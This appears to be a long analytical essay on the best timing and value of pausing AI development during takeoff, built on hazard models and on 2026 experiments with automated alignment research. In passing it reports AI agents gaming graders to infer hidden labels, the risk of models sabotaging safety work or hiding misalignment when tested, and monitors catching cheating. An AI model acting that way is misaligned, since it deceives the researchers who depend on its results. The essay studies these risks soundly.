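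Bostrom gave more or less that reply to LessWrong commenters who had raised similar points. He would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but he thinks it may be part of a better one, so its implications are worth knowing. He had planned a second analysis, on how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside. He pointed out that people's wider concerns include love for their children, which favours a later launch, and love for their parents, which favours an earlier one. He thinks his calculations are useful to whoever makes the decision. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

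Bostrom concedes a good deal in his reply. The launch dates in his tables don't show how to reduce catastrophic risk, and he doesn't claim they do. But Haggstrom's criticism does not affect the claim about research productivity. Someone who shares Haggstrom's values and also believes in the burst in research productivity should want no hurry before AGI and a pause once it exists. The two kinds of delay compete only if the total is limited, as in the running example, where it is one year. Bostrom's assumed rates would then favour saving most of that year until after AGI arrives.

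### AI that speeds up capability research even more

Dickens, who wants a pause as soon as possible, argues that AI able to speed up safety work will also speed up capability work, and will probably be better at it. AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results, and capability progress is easy to measure. Recent models have improved more in mathematics and coding than in writing and philosophy. Much safety research is closer to philosophy because its results are hard to measure. A developer can see at once whether a change makes training faster, but not whether a test for deception would work on a system smarter than the people who designed the test.

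How strong this objection is depends on how developers use the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI triples the speed of safety research and speeds up capability research tenfold. At full speed, each step up in capability takes a tenth of the time, so safety researchers get only three tenths as much done before the next step as they would have without AI. In a pause, the capability speed-up does not matter, and a month of safety research achieves what used to take three. A slowdown falls between the two, and would have to cut the pace of capability research by 70 percent to restore the old ratio of safety to capability research.

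If Dickens is right about the imbalance, a full-speed takeoff is more dangerous, and pausing during takeoff becomes more valuable compared with continuing. This most weakens the case for relying on AI help without a pause. But Dickens replies, with good reason, that the same AI makes a late pause harder to enforce, since a small group with a strong model could continue in secret.

The measurement problem also limits how far the safety yield can rise. AI may help a lot with the parts of safety research that people can score, such as building a monitor and checking how often it catches planted sabotage. But if the remaining work is mostly judgments that nobody can score, it will slow the rest, and a system that triples the output of experiments may raise the yield by much less.

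### Help from AI that nobody yet trusts

Researchers who use AI for safety research would be relying on a system whose own alignment is in doubt. A misaligned model might sabotage the work, and even an aligned one might produce convincing but wrong results. The risk is greatest for open-ended questions, because humans can't easily check the answers. These are also the questions where AI help would be most valuable.

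Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model only work they can check. They can run its code, repeat its experiments and have older, better-understood models review the output. But checking takes human time, so the speed-up is smaller than the model's ability alone would allow. The time needed for checking is a reason to pause rather than continue at full speed. In a fast takeoff, only a few months may separate a model good enough to do most safety research from one too capable for humans to supervise. A pause between those two points gives researchers longer to use the first kind of model and to find out how far they can trust it.

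Studying a system takes less trust than putting it to work, because the researchers draw the conclusions, but they still need to see its real behaviour. In a criticism of a different essay, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or the extent of its abilities. He cites growing evidence that such awareness is beginning to emerge in current models. If a system does hide these things, some of the confidence that researchers gain from probing the real system could be false, and the measured risk would fall faster than the actual risk.

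### Whether there would be a burst at all

Nobody can yet measure how quickly risk falls once researchers have an AGI to study, so Bostrom had to choose the rates. The preference for late months depends entirely on this choice. If research lowered risk at the same continuous rate r before and after AGI arrived, the risk at launch would be p₀e^(−rT), where T is the total time until launch. An extra month would then lower that risk by the same amount whether it came before or after AGI.

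Some opponents of any pause doubt that it would produce much safety research, even after the threshold. They think researchers learn to make AI safe largely through a loop in which companies release systems, see what goes wrong in ordinary use, and fix it in the next version. Holding back an AGI from general release breaks that loop. Confined tests can reveal some of the problems that widespread use would, but probably not all of them. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers would preserve more of the loop but create more state hazard.

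A sudden burst of safety progress also requires a sharp threshold. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a continuous process of small advances and releases, and he thinks his reasoning should still apply. The general trade-off between waiting and launching probably does, but the burst is less certain. If each model is only slightly different from the last, researchers get some of the benefit of studying the real system from the models before it. Safety research would then become gradually more productive during Phase 1, and hurrying through the end of Phase 1 would lose some of its most productive months.

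The difficulty is greater within takeoff because there is no single real system to study. A developer at full speed would replace its best model several times in 18 months. A pause at the Automated Coder would let researchers learn a great deal about that system, but only the results that still hold for its successors would protect anyone later. A pause near the end of takeoff would let them study the most dangerous system directly, though at a much higher state hazard.

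## How fast safety research must improve for a later pause to be better

A developer that can delay for only one year might wait to pause until its models are strong enough to make that year more productive. But it would train those models without the protection an earlier pause could have provided. Gan derives an exact condition for when waiting is worthwhile.

### Comparing two start dates

A pause could start at either of two dates during takeoff, t₁ or a later date t₂. It would last equally long and put the same share of compute into safety research in either case. Afterward, the developer would go through the remaining capability levels at its full-speed pace, without using the compute that has built up to go faster.

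Waiting from t₁ to t₂ has one possible benefit. If stronger models make safety research more productive, or if newer results stay useful for longer, the later pause gives more protection from t₂ onwards. But the developer forgoes the protection that the earlier pause would have given between t₁ and t₂, and it spends the pause with a more dangerous model. Waiting lowers total risk only if the extra protection is greater than the protection forgone plus the increase in exposure, meaning the hazard that builds up during the pause itself. In symbols, the condition is

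∫ from t₂ to T of λ(e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)) du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(1 − e^(−z₁)) du + E₂ − E₁.

Here λ is the hazard at each date u on the full-speed path, and T is the end of takeoff. For pauses 1 and 2, z₁ and z₂ are the knowledge from each pause that still protects at date u, and E₁ and E₂ are the exposure during each pause.

In Gan's main comparison, the developer pauses for twelve months and moves its capability-research compute into safety, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast as usual. If all knowledge transfers, an immediate pause of this kind removes 89 percent of later hazard and leaves a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 40 percent after a year at the usual safety share.

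With a constant yield and full transfer, the two pauses add the same knowledge, so z₁ equals z₂, the left side is zero, and waiting can only increase the risk. For example, moving the start from month 0 to month 12 gives up 0.141 of protection and adds 0.074 of exposure, which raises the risk from 15 to 31 percent.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

A test that catches deception in one model may fail on a successor that works differently. Gan calls this *transfer loss* and assumes it depends on capability gained rather than elapsed time. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. When capability rises by ΔF, existing safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its protective effect, where d sets the rate of loss. Nothing is lost if d = 0, while at d = ln 2, knowledge gained at the Automated Coder keeps half its protective effect by the end of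 takeoff.

Most of that loss comes late, because capability rises slowly at first. Knowledge from the Automated Coder loses about 12 percent of its effect by month 9 and 29 percent by month 15, and the rest of the loss comes in the last three months. Knowledge doesn't go out of date during a pause, because capability doesn't rise.

The safety yield can also change with capability. In the version where it triples over takeoff, it is 22 percent above its starting value at month 9.2 and 72 percent above at month 15. A developer that wants research to be three times as productive therefore has to wait until almost all of the danger has passed.

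### Results for a year-long pause

Gan finds the best start date for each combination of the two assumptions. The last two columns show how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent, its level at full speed.

| Yield at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives takeoff | Best start (month) | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
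| Same as at the start | 100% | 0.0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0.0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

These dates depend on two illustrative assumptions, that the yield triples and that half the knowledge is lost. If only the yield triples, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If only the knowledge is lost, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is just 0.03 points. With both, the best start is month 9.2, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent.

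That is a gain of three points, but a developer that waits too long can lose much more. Under the same favourable assumptions, Gan's equations give a risk of about 29 percent for a pause that starts at month 12 and about 40 percent for one that starts at month 15. Someone who is unsure how far takeoff has progressed should therefore prefer to start somewhat early.

Delaying the pause helps more if takeoff lasts 36 months. The best time to start is then month 21.3 with half transfer alone and month 26.1 with both assumptions, when pausing gains 6.2 points over an immediate pause. This is partly because the even split between state and step hazard makes each model less dangerous per month in a slower takeoff, so a pause at a given capability level adds less exposure.

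Gan also finds that, for any given start date, the pause that minimises cumulative hazard either lasts the full year or doesn't happen at all. Both findings apply only to single, unbroken pauses and ignore the cost to customers. (A cap on monthly hazard could also rule out some of the dates.)

### Why neither change is enough alone

The next table splits up the effect of waiting from month 0 to month 9.2. The figures, in units of cumulative hazard, come from applying Gan's condition to the same four cases.

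| Assumptions | Extra protection later | Protection forgone | Extra exposure | Net reduction from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yield, full transfer | 0 | 0.077 | 0.033 | −0.11 |
| Yield triples, full transfer | 0.053 | 0.109 | 0.034 | −0.09 |
| Constant yield, half transfer | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.024 | −0.02 |
| Yield triples, half transfer | 0.137 | 0.069 | 0.024 | +0.04 |

(The costs differ between rows partly because each case has its own hazard path, scaled to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.)

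A higher yield helps little by itself because the immediate pause already removes 89 percent of later hazard. The later pause produces 22 percent more knowledge, but this raises the share removed only to 93 percent. Even an enormous yield could remove only the remaining 11 percent. By the same equations, if all knowledge transferred, month 0 would still be the best time to start the pause even with a tenfold rise in yield over takeoff.

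Transfer loss, in which safety knowledge goes out of date, leaves more hazard for a later pause to remove. When half the knowledge goes out of date, an immediate pause removes only 67 percent of the hazard at the end of takeoff. A pause at month 9.2 avoids only the loss before that point, so 14 percent more of its knowledge survives to any later date than with an immediate pause, which is not quite enough to make up for waiting.

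Multiplying the two gains (1.22 × 1.14) gives about 1.39, so the later pause provides about 39 percent more protection in the form of surviving knowledge. There is also more hazard left for this knowledge to reduce. At the end of takeoff, the pause at month 9.2 removes 79 percent of the hazard, compared with 67 percent for the immediate pause.

Gan's comparison of start dates leaves out one effect that could favour waiting. In the baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, although compute nearly triples by month 9.2. In another version of the model, part of safety research speeds up as total compute grows. Learning would then start out about 54 percent faster in a pause that began at month 9.2 than in an immediate one, even with no change in the yield. This is a bigger boost than the tripled yield provides by that date.

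### One month compared with a year

A rising yield from safety research matters more when the pause is short. One month of research leaves over 90 percent of the later hazard in place, so better research can still reduce much of it. Gan notes that the conditions for a very short pause and a long one can give opposite answers about whether pausing later is better.

For a one-month pause spent on ordinary safety work with full transfer, a slightly later pause is better than an immediate one if the work's yield rises more than about 1.7-fold over takeoff. If the yield triples, the value of the pause rises from 0.116 at the start of takeoff to 0.121 around month 9, then falls to 0.117 by month 12. With a constant yield, it would fall to 0.088 by month 12.

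How fast safety research must improve therefore depends on how long a developer can delay. A developer that can delay for one month can reasonably wait until safety research is moderately more productive, though waiting would gain it only about 4 percent in this case. If it can delay for a year and move compute into safety research, it should wait only if early results would also go out of date.

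### Months before takeoff

Gan does not assign a value to months before the Automated Coder. Extending the basic formula to those months requires inputs that nobody has measured, so the following figures are illustrative, not findings from the literature.

Suppose a month of safety research well before takeoff adds a quarter as much knowledge as a month at the Automated Coder, and half of that knowledge still protects once takeoff begins. Suppose also that the models of that time carry no hazard of the kind counted here, so standing still costs nothing. The value of the month is then

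0.25 × 0.5 × 0.086 × 1.386 ≈ 0.015.

A month at the Automated Coder is worth 0.117, about eight times as much as the early month. In probability terms, the early month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points and the later one by about 3.

The ratio depends entirely on the guesses for early yield and for how much knowledge survives. If the early yield were half as high as at the Automated Coder and three quarters of the knowledge survived, the early month would be worth 0.045, more than a third of the later one. Bostrom's assumptions suggest a lower early yield, because his rate of safety progress, averaged over the first year after AGI arrives, is roughly five to eleven times the rate before. If the early yield were one tenth as high and half the knowledge survived, the early month would be worth only 0.006, a twentieth of the later one.

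Early delay can have low value and still reduce risk. Grace lists the objection that if early safety work is nearly useless, delay may be fine but gains little. If a month of early delay is worth one-eighth as much as a month at the Automated Coder stage, it lowers risk overall as long as it uses up less than about four days of the later delay. *Slowing AI*, a post about crunch time, argues that gaining time early mostly doesn't reduce the time available later. The main exception it gives is a leading company that uses up its lead, which it can do only once.

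The formula also accounts for only one use of time, while *Slowing AI* lists others, including governance research, government action and building up the field. It concludes that time near the end is roughly more valuable, but that how much more is unclear even for a single goal. A month that lets a government set up a competent regulator may be worth more early, because the regulator needs time to become useful.

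Early safety research could be worth more than in the illustration if it makes later research more productive. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views of research done today. On the additive view, human research adds a fixed amount to a total that AI will soon make much larger, so it matters little. On the multiplicative view, better ideas and better supervisors raise the output of all the AI researchers who come later.

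Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that research adds to, but early research could also make later research more productive. In the scenario, if one early month raised the yield of all safety research during takeoff by 1 percent, that increase would remove about 0.019 of cumulative hazard, more than the 0.015 removed by the month's direct results. The month would have to raise the yield by about 5.5 percent to match a month at the Automated Coder. That seems a lot for a typical month of research, though a month that produced a good way to check AI-written safety work might achieve it.

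### How both claims about timing can be true

In the illustrative figures, Bostrom's case for pausing once AGI exists is compatible with Gan's case for pausing in the early months of takeoff, if AGI means something close to the Automated Coder. A month's pause is worth 0.015 well before takeoff, 0.117 at the Automated Coder and 0.088 at month 12. Its value falls back to 0.015 by about month 15.6 and soon becomes negative. The best month to pause is later than most advocates of an immediate pause would choose, but long before the end of takeoff.

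Bostrom similarly concludes that time just after AGI arrives improves safety more than the same amount of time earlier or later. But by "later" he means further into a pause with the same system, whereas later months in Gan's model are less valuable because the developer has moved on to stronger systems. If both are right, and each new system brings its own short burst of safety progress, several short pauses at different capability levels might work better than one long pause, though neither model includes that option.

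If AGI means something closer to top-expert-dominating AI, the two do conflict. In Gan's scenario, even Bostrom's fastest rate of safety progress would justify standing still only until about month 16.

These results only partly support the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. The project also wants companies to advance when there is a strong safety case, because this gives them more time with capable AI that can help with safety research. That is a good reason to move past the Automated Coder if the yield rises and early results go out of date. But even when both happen, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2, when the developer has covered only 18 percent of the capability range. The case for pausing in the last few months requires a further assumption, such as a sudden jump in the yield near the end or substantial danger that continues after takeoff.

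## Evidence on whether AI speeds up safety research and whether early results last

The case for postponing a year-long pause depends on Gan's assumptions that stronger AI makes safety research more productive and that early results go out of date. Experiments from 2026 provide some evidence on both, but they measure test scores, hours and dollars rather than hazard.

### AI agents on problems with a score

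AI agents have done best on research problems where a computer can grade the answer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

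These scores exaggerate the agents' advantage. The two researchers only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit answers for grading as often as they liked. Some agents also cheated, which none of the researchers had predicted. They changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden labels, and on a set of coding problems they ran the code to see whether it was correct instead of training a model to judge it.

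The gains only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on maths and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it, but another method worked on maths and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly, but they also think the agents tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they are given.

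In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test with stricter safeguards against cheating. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that raised a small model's scores on several benchmarks without damaging its general abilities. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts,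 and none of the reported methods came from those attempts.

Twenty-eight safety researchers provided the human baseline. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The comparison is more convincing on cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher $150. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. (Neither figure includes the chips used for training.)

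Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what takeoff would require, in which an AI helps align a slightly stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is a good result for about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

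The largest example comes from security work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A computer checks every step of such a proof. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). For comparison, human experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a single operating system kernel.

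Proofs like these could make it harder for someone to steal a model, or for a model to escape confinement, but they don't make the model itself safer. They also cover only the property someone chose to prove. One of Anthropic's examples rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, for inputs up to a set size. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

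### The comparison with capability research

Agents have had similar successes in capability research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat human experts at optimising a small language model and at improving the software that runs automated experiments. It also cites OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks.

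This evidence doesn't settle whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, as Dickens expects it to. Saving a few weeks on one training job doesn't show that a whole research programme has sped up. In both the capability and safety experiments, the agents mostly succeeded by raising a score that someone else had defined. Kirgis and colleagues list the weak-to-strong experiment alongside the capability ones because the agents' task was so similar.

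Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect safety research to lag behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took only about half an hour to train. But some dangerous failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each test of a remedy would take much longer.

The experiments also can't show how quickly the safety yield rises as models improve, because they didn't give the same task to successive models. Wen and colleagues used Opus 4.6 on one problem, and Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 on others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes using logs of completed research projects to measure how well agents continue the work compared with people. Repeating that test with each new model would come much closer to measuring the yield.

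### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from the study they co-wrote with Kirgis and colleagues.

In that study, agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question.

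The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

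Two questions are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. But the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is informative because both teams used Opus 4.8. The model could beat experienced researchers' proposals when its task was to raise a score, but it failed when it had to decide for itself what would answer the question.

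Safety research includes both kinds of work:

| Type of safety research | How researchers can check success | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing known failures, such as sycophancy | Benchmarks, some of them hidden from the agents | Whether behaviour also improves in real use |
| Training strong models with weak supervision | Comparison with correct answers that the researchers hold back | Whether the method works when nobody knows the answers |
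| Securing software | A computer checks the proof | Whether the proof covers the attacks that matter |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal | Mostly human judgment | Whether the judgment is right |
| Finding new or very rare failures | No benchmark exists yet | How many failures remain |

A project can also move from unverifiable to verifiable work. Reducing deception becomes a verifiable task once somebody has built a good test for deception, but building that test is not a verifiable task. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is now the main bottleneck in alignment research, and Tolmach and Klaus say much the same about specifications.

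People still seem to matter most at this stage. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues used existing benchmarks and found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. Both results can hold if human judgment helps little in searching for a method but a lot in choosing what to test. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that current agents cannot reliably locate cheating in research work, so people can't yet leave that checking to them.

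How much the open-ended part holds back the overall yield depends on its share of the work. Suppose a share s of safety researchers' time goes to verifiable work that AI makes k times as fast, while the rest goes no faster. If safety research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1/[(1 − s) + s/k].

If half of safety research is verifiable and AI does that half ten times as fast, the research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the overall speed would only double. To triple the overall speed with a tenfold speed-up, about three quarters of the work would have to be verifiable. Nobody has measured the verifiable share, so these figures are only illustrations.

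Gan's month-nine result depends on the yield tripling within takeoff, when AI may already be doing most of the verifiable work. If verifiable work is half of the total, and already goes ten times as fast at the start of takeoff and gets no faster, the open-ended half would have to become nearly four times as fast to triple the yield. A large rise within takeoff therefore depends on AI becoming good at the kind of research that agents failed at in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

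### Whether early results last

There is less evidence on whether early results transfer to newer models, and most of it comes from the same experiments. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues started with a survey of earlier research and used it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on a 2023 technique that uses artificial examples to train models not to defer to users' opinions. The agents applied it to Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model. On jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request. They used this to edit Phi-4-mini, a 2025 model. In both cases, the best method improved the newer model's results on the benchmark the agents never saw.

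When Chen and colleagues ran the sycophancy agents without the survey, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 percent with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly luck. If the difference is real, earlier human research made the AI researchers about 40 percent more productive by this measure, which supports the multiplicative view of research done before takeoff.

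Older methods for weak supervision did less well. Wen and colleagues tested several on Qwen3-4B-Base, a strong model from 2025, and most scored only about 0.2. These methods may never have worked well on this version of the problem, so the low scores don't prove that the methods have become outdated.

Some ways of checking models become less useful over time. Reading models' written reasoning has become a less reliable check, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks also need adjusting as models improve, because the tasks become too easy. Losing a check may matter more than losing a training method, because developers who can't measure a failure also can't tell whether their training methods still fix it.

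In the successful cases, the old idea was still useful, but to protect the new model the agents had to adapt the idea, train the model and test it again. This can count as transfer in Gan's model if developers repeat that work for every new AI model. For known failures, the work may not take long, since the agents needed two or three days. A developer could usually spare that much time even in an 18-month takeoff.

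New kinds of failure would be a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too minor in weaker models to justify a test, but become dangerous in stronger ones. They suggest training a model to predict each generation's failures from information about earlier ones. Developers could check its predictions against past generations to judge how far they can rely on what they learned from older models.

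None of this confirms or refutes Gan's illustrative assumption that half of all safety knowledge goes out of date during takeoff. The experiments span a few years of ordinary progress and models less than five times as large as the originals, and the change during takeoff could be much greater. Measuring this directly would mean applying one method, unchanged, to several successive models and recording how much of its effect remained.

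### From test scores to hazard

Estimating Gan's safety yield from these results requires knowing how much of the hazard comes from failures that researchers can already test for. Suppose, for illustration, that a new training method halves both these failures and the hazard they cause. If these failures account for the whole hazard, the method adds ln 2, or 0.69, to safety knowledge, which equals about eight months of research at Gan's yield of 0.086 a month. If they account for half the hazard, the method is worth 3.3 months of research, and if they account for a tenth, about 18 days.

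The assumption that hazard falls in proportion to the test results is doubtful. A very capable model might cause a catastrophe with one bad decision in a situation that no benchmark resembles. A model might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the early version of Opus 4.8 more likely to recognise tests. That makes the score more trustworthy, but the score still doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe in real use.

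The results are more useful for judging when a month of delay starts to yield more safety research. Agents can already do some verifiable safety research cheaply, so part of the increase people expect from powerful AI has come before the Automated Coder. Their help makes a month of delay before takeoff more productive and leaves less to gain from saving the delay for later.

The rest of the increase depends largely on when AI becomes good at open-ended research. If that happens soon after the Automated Coder arrives, a pause a few months into takeoff could be the most productive. If it happens only as AI approaches top-expert level, the extra productivity would probably come too late to make a pause worthwhile in Gan's scenario.

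## How progress catches up after a pause

The formula for the value of a month of delay assumes that a developer goes back to its old pace after a pause. But chips and ideas would keep accumulating during the pause, so the developer would then pass through the later stages of takeoff faster. This would undo part of the delay, and the loss is largest for early pauses.

### How much of a year's delay survives

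Gan works out the catch-up from compute alone. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, and research speed grows with its square root, so the research capacity that compute provides doubles every twelve months. (Better models speed up research too, but that help depends on how capable the models are, not on the date.)

One unit is the work that can be done in the first twelve months of a full-speed takeoff. The whole takeoff lasts 18 months and needs 2^1.5 − 1 units, or about 1.83, with one done in the first year and 0.83 in the last six months. A developer that pauses for the first year still has one unit left at month 18. By then its capacity is 2.83 times what it was at the start and still growing, so the remaining unit takes only 5.2 months, which is how long the year's pause delays the end of takeoff.

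For a pause of δ months that starts at month z, the lost capacity is

C = 2^((z+δ)/12) − 2^(z/12).

A capability level that the developer would have reached in month t₀ now arrives in month t, where

2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C.

If a twelve-month pause starts at month 15, C is 2.38. The right-hand side at the end of takeoff is then 2.83 + 2.38 = 5.21, so takeoff ends at month 28.6, a delay of 10.6 months. This is about twice the delay from the early pause. The late pause causes a longer delay because capacity is higher by then and the developer has little time left in takeoff to go faster.

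The 5.2-month figure is Gan's, and the 10.6-month figure comes from putting month 15 into the same formula. Both depend on the assumed link between compute and research speed. If compute doubled only once a year and takeoff still lasted 18 months, the early pause would delay the end by 7.6 months. If takeoff lasted 36 months with the original compute growth, the early pause would delay the end by only 2.0 months, because the first year would supply a seventh of the total work.

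The delay also shrinks as takeoff proceeds. After the early pause, the first improvement on the Automated Coder arrives one year late, the halfway point of the capability scale is reached about six months late, and top-expert-dominating AI arrives 5.2 months late. Safety researchers therefore get most of their extra time with the weakest models.

### Why going faster can lower risk

In Gan's model, losing part of the delay to catch-up can improve safety. For example, if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 70.3 percent with catch-up. If the developer instead returned to its old pace, the same pause would raise the risk slightly, to 75.7 percent.

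The pause helps because it changes which models the developer spends its time with. It waits for a year with the Automated Coder, the least dangerous model of the takeoff period, and then spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. Step hazard is the same either way, since the developer covers the same capability range. The change in cumulative hazard is

δh(F\*) − ∫ from F\* to 1 of h(F) t₀′(F) × C/(2^(t₀(F)/12) + C) dF.

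Here F\* is the capability level at which the developer pauses, h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model at level F, and t₀′(F) is the time a full-speed developer spends per unit of capability at level F. The first term is the hazard from waiting, and the second is the hazard the developer avoids by moving faster afterwards.

The table applies both formulas to twelve-month pauses, with useless safety research and a full-speed risk of 75 percent.

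| Start of pause (month) | Delay to end of takeoff (months) | Share of the year lost to catch-up | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard avoided later | Change in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 56% | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 42% | 0.062 | 0.242 | −4.9 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 23% | 0.212 | 0.267 | −1.4 |
| 15 | 10.6 | 12% | 0.617 | 0.247 | +7.7 |

As the start date of a pause moves later, the hazard it avoids changes little, but the hazard from waiting rises more than twentyfold. The two are equal for a pause starting at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

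This result depends on late models being much more dangerous to run than early ones. If every model carried the same state hazard, a pause would always add risk, because it would still delay the end of takeoff. The result also depends on state hazard being a large part of the total. If it made up a tenth instead of half, the early pause would lower the risk by less than one point. Gan also finds a smaller effect in a 36-month takeoff, where the early pause lowers the risk by 2.3 points.

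### What catch-up costs when safety research works

If safety research is productive, time spent in the later stages is useful as well as dangerous, and a developer that rushes through them leaves its researchers less time to prepare for each new model. The next table uses Gan's equations and fitted safety yield to model a one-year pause that leaves the share of compute used for safety unchanged. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

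| Start of pause (month) | Risk if the developer resumes its old pace | Risk if it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 52% |
| 6 | 43% | 48% |
| 12 | 52% | 50% |
| 15 | 67% | 64% |

Catch-up removes about a third of the benefit of pausing at the start, which falls from 35 points to 23.

Catch-up also changes the best time to pause. If progress resumes at its old pace, a pause at the start is better than one at month 6, but with catch-up the later pause is better. It delays the end of takeoff by 7.0 months, compared with 5.2 for the earlier pause, so researchers gain more time before the most dangerous models arrive. With an ordinary safety share, the growth of compute is enough to favour waiting a few months, even if stronger models don't make research more productive and early results don't go out of date.

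The advantage of waiting to pause largely disappears if the developer moves its idle research compute into safety work, because researchers then learn so much during the pause that starting late gives up a lot of early protection. Gan estimates that, even with catch-up, the best time to start this kind of pause is month 1.5 and the remaining risk is 20 percent. If all compute serves customers during the pause, researchers learn slowly, the best start is about month 10, and the pause lowers the risk by only 12 percentage points.

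### If danger rises faster than speed

All of these figures are based on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, so going faster doesn't change the total step hazard. The usual worry about catch-up, however, is that danger rises faster than speed does.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ, to describe how hazard depends on the speed of progress. If monthly hazard is proportional to speed^ζ, the hazard from covering a given stretch of progress is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). Gan's step hazard has ζ = 1, so the hazard from that stretch doesn't depend on speed. The worry is that the true value of ζ is higher, which would make it more dangerous to cover the same stretch faster.

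The effect of a pause depends heavily on the exponent ζ in Gan's step hazard. After a year's pause at the start of takeoff, the developer at first moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause, and 1.35 times as fast by the end. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard. If we again assume that safety research is useless, the early pause then raises the risk by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause leaves the risk unchanged when ζ is about 1.6.

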